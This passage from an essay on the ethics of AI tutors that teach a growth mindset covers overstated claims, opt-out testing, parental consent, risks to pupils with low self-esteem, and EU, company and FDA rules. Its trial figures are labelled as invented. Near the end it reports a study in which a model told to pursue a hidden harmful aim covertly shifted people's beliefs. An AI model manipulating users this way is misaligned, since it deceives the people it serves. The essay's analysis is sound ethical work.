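The small average effects of mindset programmes do not make the growth message dishonest. The message is that people improve by learning, and those averages measure only the effect of hearing it. A pupil who cannot solve equations in September and can in December has become better at maths, whether or not a mindset lesson helped.

"Your ability can grow" can convey several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

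- **You can learn to solve equations that you cannot solve now.** This is true of nearly every pupil, and a good tutor can demonstrate it within a week.
- **Your general intelligence can rise a lot if you work hard.** This goes beyond the evidence, given how stable cognitive ability tends to be.
- **Believing that you can improve will raise your marks.** On average it seems to help slightly, if at all.
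- **Anyone who works hard enough can reach the top.** No mindset trial supports this, and a pupil who believes it may blame themselves for falling short.

An assistant can state only the first claim and still leave a pupil believing the last. Pearson's message continued, "Success takes hours and hours of practice". That is true of most programmers, but a struggling student could easily read it as a promise that practice will bring success. To test for this, the developer should ask users what they think the assistant told them to expect. If marks have a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is less than one mark. Pupils who expect ten extra marks from the lessons have formed a false belief, even if every sentence they read was accurate.

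An honest version for the pupil with 65% might be: "You've learned fractions this term, and most people who practise equations get better at them. I can't tell you how fast you'll improve." It may motivate pupils less than a grander message, and the developer can measure whether it does, but the grander message would be false either way.

### Stopping and undoing

A developer can promise that users may leave at any time, but cannot promise that leaving will restore the beliefs they had before opening the app. Participants in the humility trial still rated themselves as humbler two weeks after a conversation of about 12 minutes.

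The developer can at least make it easy for pupils to opt out. Simulated pupils could ask the assistant to stop discussing mindset, then continue for another 20 conversations about maths. Each time the assistant raised the subject again uninvited would count as a failure. In the trial with real pupils, the developer should check that those who opt out get equally good exercises and explanations, because pupils are not free to refuse lessons about themselves if they must accept them to get help with homework.

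People can undo a belief only if they can question it. When users leave, the developer could offer them a short, fair account of the evidence against the growth message, including the trials that found no benefit. It could randomly assign volunteers to read this account immediately or later. Those who read it should lower their expectations to a realistic level. If the lessons have made users so certain that strong contrary evidence no longer affects them, the lessons have damaged their ability to judge the matter, which is a harm even if their marks have risen.

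### Children and passive consent

These conditions are hardest to meet with children, whom most mindset programmes target. In the Bangalore trial, pupils had to agree to take part. ClinicalTrials.Veeva records that their parents gave "passive consent", meaning only that they did not opt out.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. If a school needs a signed form from every parent, it excludes pupils whose parents are busy, forget the form or cannot read it, and those pupils may need help most. Their absence would also make the trial less representative. A 45-minute lesson with content that teachers can inspect is also fairly similar to much else that happens at school.

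Passive consent treats a parent's silence as agreement, but silence may mean approval, indifference or an unread letter. The researchers could telephone 50 randomly chosen parents and ask what they know about the study. If 20 had never heard of it, it would be misleading to say that those 20 had consented. Children's assent needs checking too, because a 12-year-old whose whole class is opening laptops may not feel able to refuse. Someone other than the teacher could ask pupils privately whether they thought they could say no, and what they thought would have happened if they had.

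Passive consent is much easier to defend for one scripted lesson than for an assistant that talks to a child about their abilities every evening, in conversations that no adult reads. For such an assistant, a parent should actively agree, and the child should be able to refuse even if the parent has agreed. The developer should ask both again after a few months, when they know what the conversations are like. Consent to a trial also does not cover use after the trial. According to the registry entry, the Bangalore school may later add the lesson to its normal curriculum, at which point parents might be unable to opt out.

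### Who may accept a risk to a minority

In the invented trial of the maths lessons, the pass rate fell by 15 percentage points among the fifth of pupils with low self-esteem and rose by 10 among the rest. In a year group of 100, three fewer pupils with low self-esteem would pass, and eight more of the others would. Someone who only counted passes would release the lessons to everybody, because five more pupils would pass overall.

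Doctors accept treatments that harm some patients, but the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who might benefit. If nobody could predict which pupils the lessons would harm, every pupil would face similar odds of harm and benefit, and an informed adult could reasonably accept that risk. But once the developer knows that self-esteem affects the result, it also knows that the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit for pupils with low self-esteem. Extra passes among other pupils don't compensate those who fail, and asking pupils with low self-esteem to consent on the basis of the average result would mislead them.

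The developer can easily solve this by giving the pupils at risk ordinary maths practice instead. It could truthfully tell them that pupils who answered the opening questions as they did have learned more from direct practice, without saying that they have low self-esteem.

The decision is harder when the developer suspects that the system harms some users but cannot identify them, as is often the case when the bounds on the fraction harmed are wide. Withholding the system would protect those users but deprive others of its benefits. Adults can decide for themselves if they are told the plausible range of harm as well as the average benefit. Parents can accept a risk to their own child for that child's likely benefit, but it is much harder to justify accepting it for the benefit of other people's children. Neither the developer nor a school that wants better results should decide alone how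 much harm is tolerable. People from the groups at risk should help set that limit before the trial, because a promising average result could bias the decision.

### Current rules

The law is less strict than these conditions. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

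The ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so it can apply even if the developer did not intend the distortion. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A hidden growth lesson that only wasted a pupil's time would probably be legal, but one that used deceptive techniques and drove vulnerable pupils to serious self-harm might well be illegal.

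AI companies set stricter standards for their own models. In its Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to use manipulation or conceal relevant facts to steer users towards the model's own agenda. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic also treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. These standards are close to the conditions on truth and openness, but they describe what the companies want, so a developer still has to test how a model behaves under the developer's own instructions. In a study by Smith and colleagues, instructing a Google model to pursue a hidden, harmful aim was enough to make it shift people's beliefs.

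In the United States, how an AI system is regulated depends largely on what its developer claims it does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to treat a disease, but generally leaves low-risk products for general wellness alone. An assistant sold as a treatment for depression would therefore face requirements that the same assistant might avoid if it were sold as a way to build confidence. In November 2025, when the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health, it asked an advisory committee what evidence it should require before such devices go on sale and how companies should monitor them afterwards. The developer of a maths assistant that teaches a growth mindset makes no medical claim, so it would probably not need the FDA's approval even if some users were depressed.
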